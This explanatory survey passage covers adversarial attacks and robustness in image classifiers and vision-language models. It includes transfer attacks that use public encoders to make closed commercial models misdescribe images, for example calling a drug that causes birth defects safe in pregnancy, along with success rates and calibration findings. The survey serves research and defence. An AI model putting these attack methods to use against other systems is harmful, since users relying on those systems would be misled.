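A colour attack searches for a single colour adjustment to the whole photograph that causes an error. In 2018 Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images while keeping their brightness, which reduced a VGG16 network's accuracy to 5.7%. Later methods adjust colours more selectively, for instance by keeping skin and sky in plausible colours. Shape attacks move each pixel a small distance and neighbouring pixels almost together, so the picture bends smoothly. A common example is StAdv, by Xiao and colleagues.

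*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested several defended networks against attacks of these kinds. One used a defence that suppresses fine detail, where ordinary adversarial perturbations are concentrated. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.4% on clean images, 2.0% under a colour attack called ACE and zero under StAdv. Colour shifts are smooth over large areas, so suppressing fine detail does not remove them.

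A budget for all these changes would have to measure how different two pictures look. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) does this by feeding both images to a trained network and comparing its internal activations. If $\phi(x)$ lists the normalised activations for image $x$, the distance is essentially

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

In 2020, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed attacks limited by a perceptual distance computed with a neural network. Such an attack may combine changes of colour, shape and texture, provided the total distance stays under the limit. This distance tracks human judgement better than pixel norms do, but because it depends on a neural network, an attacker may find changes that measure as small but that a person sees at once.

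Researchers also use LPIPS to check how visible an attack is. *IAP* (2025) presents a method for making patches that blend into the picture. With a circular patch covering 11% of the image, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time at an LPIPS distance of 0.085, where 0 means identical. A patch can therefore cover a large area and still be much less conspicuous than the toaster sticker.

### Attacks of mixed kinds, and compression

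A network that withstands one kind of change may fail on another, even after training on both. Xie and colleagues compared existing methods for training on several attacks at once, using a ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. RAMP gave 25.5% accuracy under an l-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, but only 2.9% under the ACE colour attack. MNG gave 4.7% and 30.3% respectively. Averaging over the two attacks would hide both weaknesses. The figures do not show which attack is more dangerous in general, because the colour attacks have no budget comparable to 8/255.

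Compression can weaken an attack when it comes afterwards but strengthen it when it comes first. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 that was 79.3% accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images. The single-step attack FGSM lowered its accuracy to 23.4%. Saving the attacked images as JPEG files raised accuracy to 45.9%, because the compression removed part of the perturbation. When they compressed the images first and then attacked the compressed versions, accuracy fell to 8.5%. They argue that compression moves images closer to the decision boundary. For 100 test images, the share of nearby points that the network labelled correctly shrank as compression became stronger.

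The size of this effect is uncertain. The paper gives both 23.4% and 10.0% as the accuracy under plain FGSM at the same stated budget. In its comparison across several budgets, compressing first lowered accuracy only slightly, from 42.1% to 38.2% at ε = 0.02 and from 4.5% to 3.8% at ε = 0.08.

The recovery after compression is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attack did not account for the JPEG step. An attacker who expects compression can approximate it with a smooth function when computing the gradient, the technique Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding.

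### Speech and text

Attacks on speech recognition closely resemble attacks on images, because a recording is also a long list of numbers. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source transcription system. For every recording they tried, they found a quiet addition that made the system output a sentence of their choice. The altered recordings were more than 99.9% similar to the originals. They fed the files directly to the system, and the additions stopped working when the recordings were played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

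Unlike a pixel's brightness, a letter cannot change by a small amount, so an attacker can only use the gradient to estimate which replacement would do the most damage. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and other researchers published in 2017, works this way. Their news classifier labeled a sentence about the 100th birthday of the Soweto township as world news with 57% confidence. After they changed "mood" to "mooP", it labeled the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence.

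Small changes are also harder to define for text than for images. Inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Limiting the number of changed letters or words therefore does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same, whereas a tiny limit on pixel changes nearly always preserves it. Researchers have to check the meaning separately, with human readers or with another model, which may make mistakes.

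### Meaningless images and difficult photographs

Two other kinds of failure are often discussed alongside adversarial examples, although neither involves a small change to a correctly classified image. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced "fooling images", which look like static or abstract patterns to a person but which networks classify with high confidence. They started from random images and kept the alterations that raised the network's confidence in a chosen class. Networks classified some of the results as handwritten digits with 99.99% confidence, and the median confidence for the ImageNet patterns was 88%. These images belong to none of the available classes, so the network should not classify them confidently, and clean and robust accuracy do not apply to them.

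Hendrycks and other researchers released ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered natural photographs, in 2019. They collected pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified only about 2% of them correctly. OpenAI reported 77% accuracy for its largest CLIP model in 2021, so most of the photographs contain enough information for a correct answer. ImageNet-A measures accuracy on unusual scenes, backgrounds and viewpoints, and a network can improve on it without becoming more resistant to PGD.

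## Do large vision-language models fail on the same changes?

Large vision-language models give text answers to questions about photographs, charts and documents. In tests from 2026, mild versions of most common corruptions reduced their accuracy only slightly, while warping, rotation and heavy noise reduced it a lot. The models are also vulnerable to adversarial images. With the strongest methods, small changes computed on public networks misled closed commercial models in most trials.

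### How a model reads a picture

A vision-language model usually joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 lists. A small connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer from the lists and the question. Many open models use CLIP or a similar encoder whose weights anyone can download. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their encoders' weights.

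A model can often guess the answer from the question alone, so accuracy by itself does not show how much the picture matters. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore tested each model with the clean image and again with no image. They call the difference visual gain:

$$\text{visual gain} = \text{accuracy with the clean image} - \text{accuracy without an image}$$

They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, whose questions are mostly about what a picture shows, nine models averaged 88% with the image and 41% without it, a gain of 46.7 points. On MMMU-Pro, which has expert-level questions with ten answer options, they averaged 36% and 24%, a gain of 11.9 points, so a corruption has much less accuracy to remove. Dividing the accuracy lost to a corruption by this gain gives the share of the image's benefit that the corruption removed. On MMBench,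 the most harmful setting lowered accuracy by 30.7 points on average, about two thirds of the gain from the image.

### The 133 corrupted settings

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 models with downloadable weights from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. Two write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the main results cover the other nine. The benchmark has 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven changes without a severity, such as flips. Each model answered 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions in every setting.

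At low severity, the MMBench score fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption. Glass blur was the main exception, with an average loss of 8.1 points at low severity. The largest loss in the study was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B on images enlarged by a factor of six. The table gives the average points lost on MMBench by two of the families at low, medium and high severity.

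| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2, 0.4, 6.1 | 0.6, 1.6, 13.0 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

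Some of these weaknesses also appeared on ImageNet-C, where glass blur greatly lowered ResNet-50's score. JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's score by about 23 points but lowered these models' scores by less than one. The tests differ in their questions and severities, so only large differences like this one are informative.

Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at high severity. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points, and mirroring the image lowered them by 6.9. Part of the loss from flips may be unavoidable. A mirror image swaps left and right, so the original answer to a question about position may no longer be correct, and people also find upside-down text harder to read.

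### Why visible severity was a poor guide

High-severity JPEG compression visibly damages a picture, yet it harmed the models far less than low-severity glass blur. Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange pixels within and between the encoder's patches, so the patches no longer resemble those the encoder learned from. Compression and brightness changes leave the arrangement intact. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit every result. Shot noise moves no pixels, but at high severity it lowered the InternVL3.5 models' scores by 12.4 points. The harm from enlarging a picture is also puzzling, because enlargement discards nothing. It probably comes from cropping, or from the way the models resize or divide the larger picture.

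The severity levels are also somewhat arbitrary. Glass blur did less harm as its severity rose, and the benchmark varies only the width of its smoothing. If the swapping of nearby pixels stays the same at each level, stronger smoothing may hide the jagged edges that the swapping creates. Gaussian noise at high severity has a σ of 0.10, between the first and second of the five levels in ImageNet-C, so the benchmark provides little evidence about strong Gaussian noise.

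Within a single corruption, severity was a better guide to the loss. In about 70% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench, the loss never shrank as severity rose. The share was only 44% on MMMU-Pro, but chance probably explains much of the disorder there. The losses were small and one question is worth 0.19 points, so another sample of questions could easily have reordered the severity levels.

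### Charts, and stronger noise

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. Each model described the chart, and GPT-4o compared the description with an expert's and scored it out of 100, deducting points for errors and omissions. Rotating the chart lowered the score by 19.4 points on average, according to the paper. The scores it lists give a drop of about 18, possibly because the clean average covers all 250 charts and the rotated one only 100. GPT-5.2's score fell from 91.6 to 70.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 90.2 to 72.0. The models left things out and attached labels to the wrong parts of the chart.

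Noise changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by less than half a point but lowered Gemma 3's by about seven. Low contrast lowered the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five points each. Its effect on the other models ranged from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

Oamen and colleagues also blurred individual labels that nobody could infer from the rest of the chart, then asked the models about them. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases. In one chart the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. In 71% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it was uncertain. The two models describe clean charts almost equally well, so description quality does not reveal this difference.

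Much stronger noise does harm the newer models. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 273 multiple-choice questions that came with text, sound, and images or video. At the highest of four severities, visual noise lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.2% to 73.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 78.4% to 62.8%. At the same severity, defocus blur and low resolution each lowered accuracy by only about one point.

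Human annotators removed the pictures and recordings that they could no longer interpret. They rejected fewer than 12% of the noisy pictures, so people could still interpret most of the images that lowered the models' accuracy. For occlusion, which covers parts of the picture, they rejected 83% at the highest severity, and the published loss of about three points was measured on the easier cases that remained. The small effect of blur needs similar caution, because the models also had sound and text, which may have supplied what the blurred picture did not.

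### From one network to another

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on one network often fooled another with a different number of layers or different training images. Researchers call this transfer. It matters most for closed models, because attackers cannot compute gradients without the weights. They can instead compute the perturbed image on public networks and hope that it also fools the closed model.

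Recent attacks on vision-language models use public image encoders such as CLIP. Researchers take a photograph and an unrelated target picture, then search for a small change to the photograph that makes the encoders produce features close to those of the target. If the attack transfers to a closed model, that model describes something like the target, while a person still sees the original photograph.

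Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial examples misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They deliberately used a basic method that researchers have known for years. Across hundreds of trials on six models, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. In one demonstration, a model told a user that a drug known to cause birth defects was generally safe to take in pregnancy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help in such cases, because the model breaks no rule when it honestly answers a question about an image it has misidentified.

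According to Zhang and colleagues, images that cause misrecognition transfer consistently between models, probably because different encoders represent pictures in similar ways. Images designed to make a model break its safety rules or follow hidden instructions transfer unreliably.

### Scoring a description

A vision-language model's description of an image can be partly right, unlike a classifier's single label, so researchers need another way to count successful attacks. In the most common procedure, the attacked model describes both the altered photograph and the untouched target picture. A second model, usually GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of about 0.5 or above counts as a success.

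If the original photograph shows a dog and the target shows a clock tower, "a stone tower with a clock" would score high and "a brown dog on grass" would score close to zero. "A dog in front of a tall building" would score somewhere in between, and whether it counts would depend on the threshold.

The choice of threshold has a large effect. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-5.4 with 1,000 image pairs. Their success rate was 44.5% at a threshold of 0.5 and 75.4% at 0.3.

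A loose threshold can also count successes that the attack did not cause. On almost all models in the same study, several older attacks had success rates of 0% to 2% at a threshold of 0.5. On Gemma 3, their rates were 9% to 16% at 0.5, and three of them reached 54% to 68% at 0.3. The most likely explanation is that Gemma's descriptions resemble one another whatever the picture shows. Scoring unaltered photographs the same way would show how often such successes occur without an attack.

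The procedure also misses errors. If the altered photograph of the dog makes a model describe a cat, the answer is wrong, but the attack counts as a failure because the target was a clock tower. Asking questions with known answers avoids this problem. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, did this with six commercial models, using images from a set of 300. The models' accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on attacked ones. M-Attack, an older method, produced the target description in only about 40% of trials on nearly the same models, but it still cut accuracy to 29.3%.

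### Success rates in 2026

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested five commercial models in August 2026, using 1,000 image pairs per model, an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. Their attack succeeded in 66.7% of trials on average. The table compares it with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average in their test.

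| Model | New attack (%) | MPCAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6 | 29.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 71.3 |

Other groups report both higher and lower figures. Nie and colleagues averaged 77.1% over ten commercial models with the same budget and number of pairs. All three groups attacked GPT-5.4 and also ran two older methods, M-Attack and its successor M-Attack-V2. This makes it possible to separate differences between attacks from differences between tests. The success rates on GPT-5.4, in per cent, were:

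| Study | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | The study's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 23.4 | 37.9 | 44.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 21.9 | 38.3 | 67.2 |
| Nie and colleagues | 29.1 | 46.5 | 77.2 |

The same older attack varied by up to nine points between studies, while the new attacks differed by 33, so most of the spread comes from the attacks. Sample size also matters. On six slightly older commercial models, Jia and colleagues measured an average of 85.5% with 100 pairs and 75.0% with 1,000. They had chosen the attack's settings on a sample of 100, which may have favoured it in the smaller test.

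The budget in these studies is 16/255, four times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and attack success rates fall quickly as it shrinks. Yuan and colleagues tested 100 pairs on three commercial models and found average success rates of 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. Nie and colleagues did better with small budgets, reaching 47.7% at 8/255 and 81.4% at 16/255 over six models. A change of 16 brightness steps can be visible in a smooth area such as the sky, and 32 steps is well beyond what researchers normally consider hard to see.

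The attackers behind the 4% figure had no access to the weights and needed one particular wrong description, so the figure does not show that closed models are robust at 4/255. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers fail under much smaller changes, but in those experiments the attacker has the weights and often accepts any wrong label. A comparable measurement for GPT or Claude would require the weights, which only their developers have.

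Transfer also depends on the public networks used. When Yuan and colleagues computed their images on one encoder instead of three, the average success rate on the three commercial models dropped from 60% to about 14%.

Simple image processing weakens these attacks but does not stop them. Jia and colleagues processed the altered images in several ways before passing them to six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. The researchers had not adapted the attack to either step, so both would probably protect less against an attacker who did.

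### Does reasoning help?

The evidence so far suggests that reasoning at length before answering does not help a model notice that something is wrong with a picture. Yuan and colleagues compared three commercial models with and without extended reasoning, and the attack success rate changed by less than three percentage points in each case. On GPT-5.5, Nie and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. The encoder has already processed the altered image when the reasoning begins, so the model reasons from the wrong features.

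Reasoning did not protect against corruptions either. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 50.0% of the clean MMMU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version. Under corruption, the reasoning version lost 3.8 points on average, while the ordinary version lost about half a point. The reasoning version seems to lose more because it makes more use of the picture.

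### Scale and web data

Larger models were a little more robust to common corruptions. Within the InternVL3.5 family, the average drop in MMBench score fell from about 3.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.7 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-VL showed no steady trend with size. On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen3-VL model's score dropped more than that of the smallest, which gained so little from the image that corrupting it hardly mattered.

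The six Gemini models tested by Kang and colleagues were more accurate on clean inputs than the eight open models, but strong visual noise reduced accuracy by about 11 points in both groups. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) blurred 100 images that a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion had both handled correctly, and each model's accuracy fell by three points. That sample is too small to reveal a modest difference between the models, and the larger one also ran at reduced numerical precision.

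JPEG compression now barely reduces accuracy, probably because the models train on web data, which is full of compressed photographs. None of these studies compared the same model trained with and without web images, so this explanation is an inference. Training on web images also doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions, since CLIP has low accuracy under the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C.

Newer and larger models are only slightly and inconsistently more robust to adversarial images. The 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but the method reached only 22% to 29% on GPT-5.4. Stricter scoring may explain part of that drop, because M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 55.4% at a threshold of 0.3. The attack by Jia and colleagues was less successful on the GPT-5.6 models (56% to 61%) than on GPT-5.5 (70%), and less successful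 on Claude Opus 5 (76%) than on Opus 4.8 (82%), but more successful on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81%) than on 3.5 Flash (78%). They had tuned their attack on the older models, which may explain some of the apparent improvement in GPT and Claude.

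## Why is the wrong answer often given with high confidence?

A classifier's confidence depends on how far its top score exceeds the others, and a perturbed image can give the wrong class a much higher score than the rest. As corruptions grow more severe, confidence usually falls more slowly than accuracy. Many adversarial attacks also raise confidence in the wrong answer as a side effect of how they search for a perturbation.

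### From a lead to a probability

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest term shows that the probability of the top class depends only on its leads over the others:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)} + \dots + e^{-(z_1 - z_m)}}$$

If the scores for cat, dog and frog are 9, 3 and 1, cat's leads of 6 and 8 contribute 0.0025 and 0.0003 to the denominator, so the probability of cat is 0.997. Scores of −1, −7 and −9 give the same probability because the leads are the same, even though all three scores are low. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed classes, so none is left for "none of these". The formula doesn't compare the image with the training data, so a photograph of a teapot could also be classified as a cat with 99.7% confidence.

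Training rewards a network for becoming more confident even when its answer is already right. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the cross-entropy loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a 110-layer ResNet was on average much more confident than accurate on CIFAR-100, while the confidence of the old five-layer LeNet was close to its accuracy. Late in training a 110-layer network, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks were generally more overconfident, although the paper does not claim to have shown the cause.

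### Calibration and its measurement

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Written for every confidence level $p$, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\big) = p$$

A test set contains too few images at any exact confidence to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare the accuracy of each bin, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, with its average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

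$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 200 images, where all the other bins are empty.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 120 | 96 | 80 | 0.60 × 16 = 9.6 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 66 | 60 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 |
| 40–50% | 30 | 45 | 50 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 |

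The ECE is about 11.9 percentage points, but it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This network is overconfident in the top two bins and slightly underconfident in the lowest.

A network can also have a low ECE when its confidence does not help identify wrong answers. For example, if a network is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence, its ECE is zero, but right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

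### Confidence under common corruptions

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 16 corruption types at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity rose. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median expected calibration error (ECE) over the corrupted versions was 12.7 points, and it was at least 28.8 points for a quarter of them.

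*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. On these images, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points. As the corruptions became more severe, ECE grew for the older networks and shrank for the newer ones.

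Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks. The newer ones started out underconfident and the shift partly cancelled this, so their results do not mean that they recognise damaged images. When Hekler and colleagues trained BEiT and ConvNeXt further on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted those, calibration error again rose with classification error. Hekler and colleagues attribute the pattern on ImageNet to pretraining on huge sets of similar images, but they did not test this explanation separately.

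A vision-language model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to the words of its answer or the number it writes when a user asks how sure it is. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports the first kind for models that take several media at once. As corruption increased, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the confidence of six of the eight models stayed at or near 100% at every level of corruption.

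*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared both kinds of confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model was tested on 100 food photographs, with four possible answers each, under six kinds of damage typical of phone cameras. Its stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. In the strongest low-light condition, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%.

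The word probabilities were more informative than the stated confidence. Under strong glare, which caused 13 errors, their AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the stated confidence. Under strong motion blur, it was 0.96 compared with 0.57. Some of the other AUROC values mean little because, at 99% accuracy, they depend on a single wrong answer. In severe low light, which caused many errors, the AUROC of the word probabilities was only 0.62. Ferdous used one prompt to obtain the stated confidence and acknowledges that this may partly explain why it hardly varied.

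### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy in noise?

*Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025), the most direct test on vision-language models, asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to answer questions about pictures and state their confidence. It applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression to the pictures at five severities. On the easier questions, every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy at every severity. As severity rose, accuracy fell while confidence stayed fairly stable, and the widening gap was clearest with Gaussian noise.

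In the original version of one picture, GPT-4 Vision identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. At the second severity level of noise, it answered that there was "nothing unusual", again with 95% confidence.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the easier set had only 36 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models also refused to answer questions about some of the noisiest pictures. The researchers left refusals out of both averages and consider refusing the right behaviour when a picture is unreadable. Ferdous's low-light condition included Gaussian noise as well as dimming, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the noise.

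### How an attack raises confidence

PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps and does not stop when the label changes. Each further step is meant to lower the probability of the correct class, which raises the total probability of the other classes. If most of that increase goes to one class, the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

In the linear classifier used earlier to explain noise, with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1, the correct class scored 20 higher than the only other class. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can reduce this margin by 96, so the wrong class scores 76 higher and its probability is within about 10⁻³³ of 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 rarely causes an error in this classifier, and when it does, the wrong class scores only about 1.5 higher on average, which corresponds to a confidence of 82%.

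Adversarial examples need not be misclassified with high confidence. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are almost tied, so neither can have a probability much above 50%. The panda labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence came from FGSM, which applies the full allowed perturbation in one step.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how PGD changed the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Average confidence was 94.9% on clean test images and 100.0%, after rounding, on attacked ones. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, so the attack could continue further past the decision boundary. The AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones by confidence was 0.034, which means the attacked image nearly always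 had the higher confidence, and a rule that rejected low-confidence answers would have rejected the clean images first.

An attacker can also change a network's confidence without changing the predicted label. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes attacks that need few queries to make a network overconfident or underconfident. A test of robust accuracy would miss them because accuracy stays the same. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a similar search for images that a network still classifies correctly but with little confidence.

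### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence is unavoidable for a large family of networks if the input can be moved far enough. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input, $z_k = v_k^\top x + a_k$.

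Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)^\top x + (a_k - a_l)$$

The first part grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed. For almost every starting point, one class has the steepest slope, so its lead over every other class grows without limit and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which is a mild condition for a trained network. With a slope of 0.5 and a constant of −1, the lead is 4 at $\alpha = 10$ and 49 at $\alpha = 100$. With two classes, a lead of 4 gives 98% confidence.

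The result does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then clipped the values to the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. A network can therefore be confident on meaningless pictures, like the fooling images described earlier, even when their pixel values are valid.

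The theorem describes what happens as the distance grows without limit. It does not explain why a decision boundary would lie so close to a clean photograph that a change of a few brightness steps alters the answer. Another of their experiments supports treating distant inputs and small changes as separate problems. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to give all ten classes equal probability on blurred noise images. Its average confidence on such images fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its confidence on adversarial examples remained at 100.0%.

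A stricter version of the training also searched around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and lowered the confidence there. Confidence on adversarial examples then averaged 63.3%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. But using confidence to separate adversarial examples from clean images still worked about as well as guessing (AUROC 0.51).

### What reduces overconfidence, and where it fails

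Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Researchers choose $T$ after training, using labelled images held out from training. With $T = 3$, the scores 9, 3 and 1 become 3, 1 and 0.33, and the confidence drops from 99.7% to 83%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If the networks disagree about an image, the averaged prediction is less confident than the individual predictions. Ovadia and colleagues compared both methods on corrupted images. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE, in percentage points, over the corrupted versions of each test set.

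| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped much less on the worse-calibrated versions because a constant that suits clean images is too small for badly damaged ones. Hekler and colleagues found that it even raised EVA's ECE, by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. EVA is underconfident on clean images, so the scaling probably increased its confidence, which was the wrong correction once accuracy had dropped. The same thing happened with Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence, which was also too low on clean images. Ferdous fitted $T = 0.5$ on those images, and the ECE in severe low light rose from 65.0 to 75.6 points.

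Five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, and a single network with twice as many filters did not match it. However, every member of an ensemble must be run on each image. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested them on real changes such as a new hospital scanner or a new region. Ensembles were again among the best methods, and starting from a large pretrained model also helped. Better calibration on the changed images often came with worse calibration on the unchanged ones. None of these tests included an attacker, who could compute a perturbation against all the members at once.

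Adversarial training lowers confidence. Salvatore and colleagues put the confidence of adversarially trained networks at 60% to 70% on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, while ordinary networks often reach 95% or more. A likely reason is that many training examples remain misclassified and the loss penalises confident errors heavily. If such a network classifies 85% of clean images correctly, it is underconfident on them.

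*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski et al., 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same designs. Under the PGD attack, the ordinary CIFAR networks were more confident when wrong than when right, unlike the adversarially trained ones. But on clean images, under common corruptions and under the gradient-free Square Attack, confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both groups. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks adapt to the kind of attack used in training.

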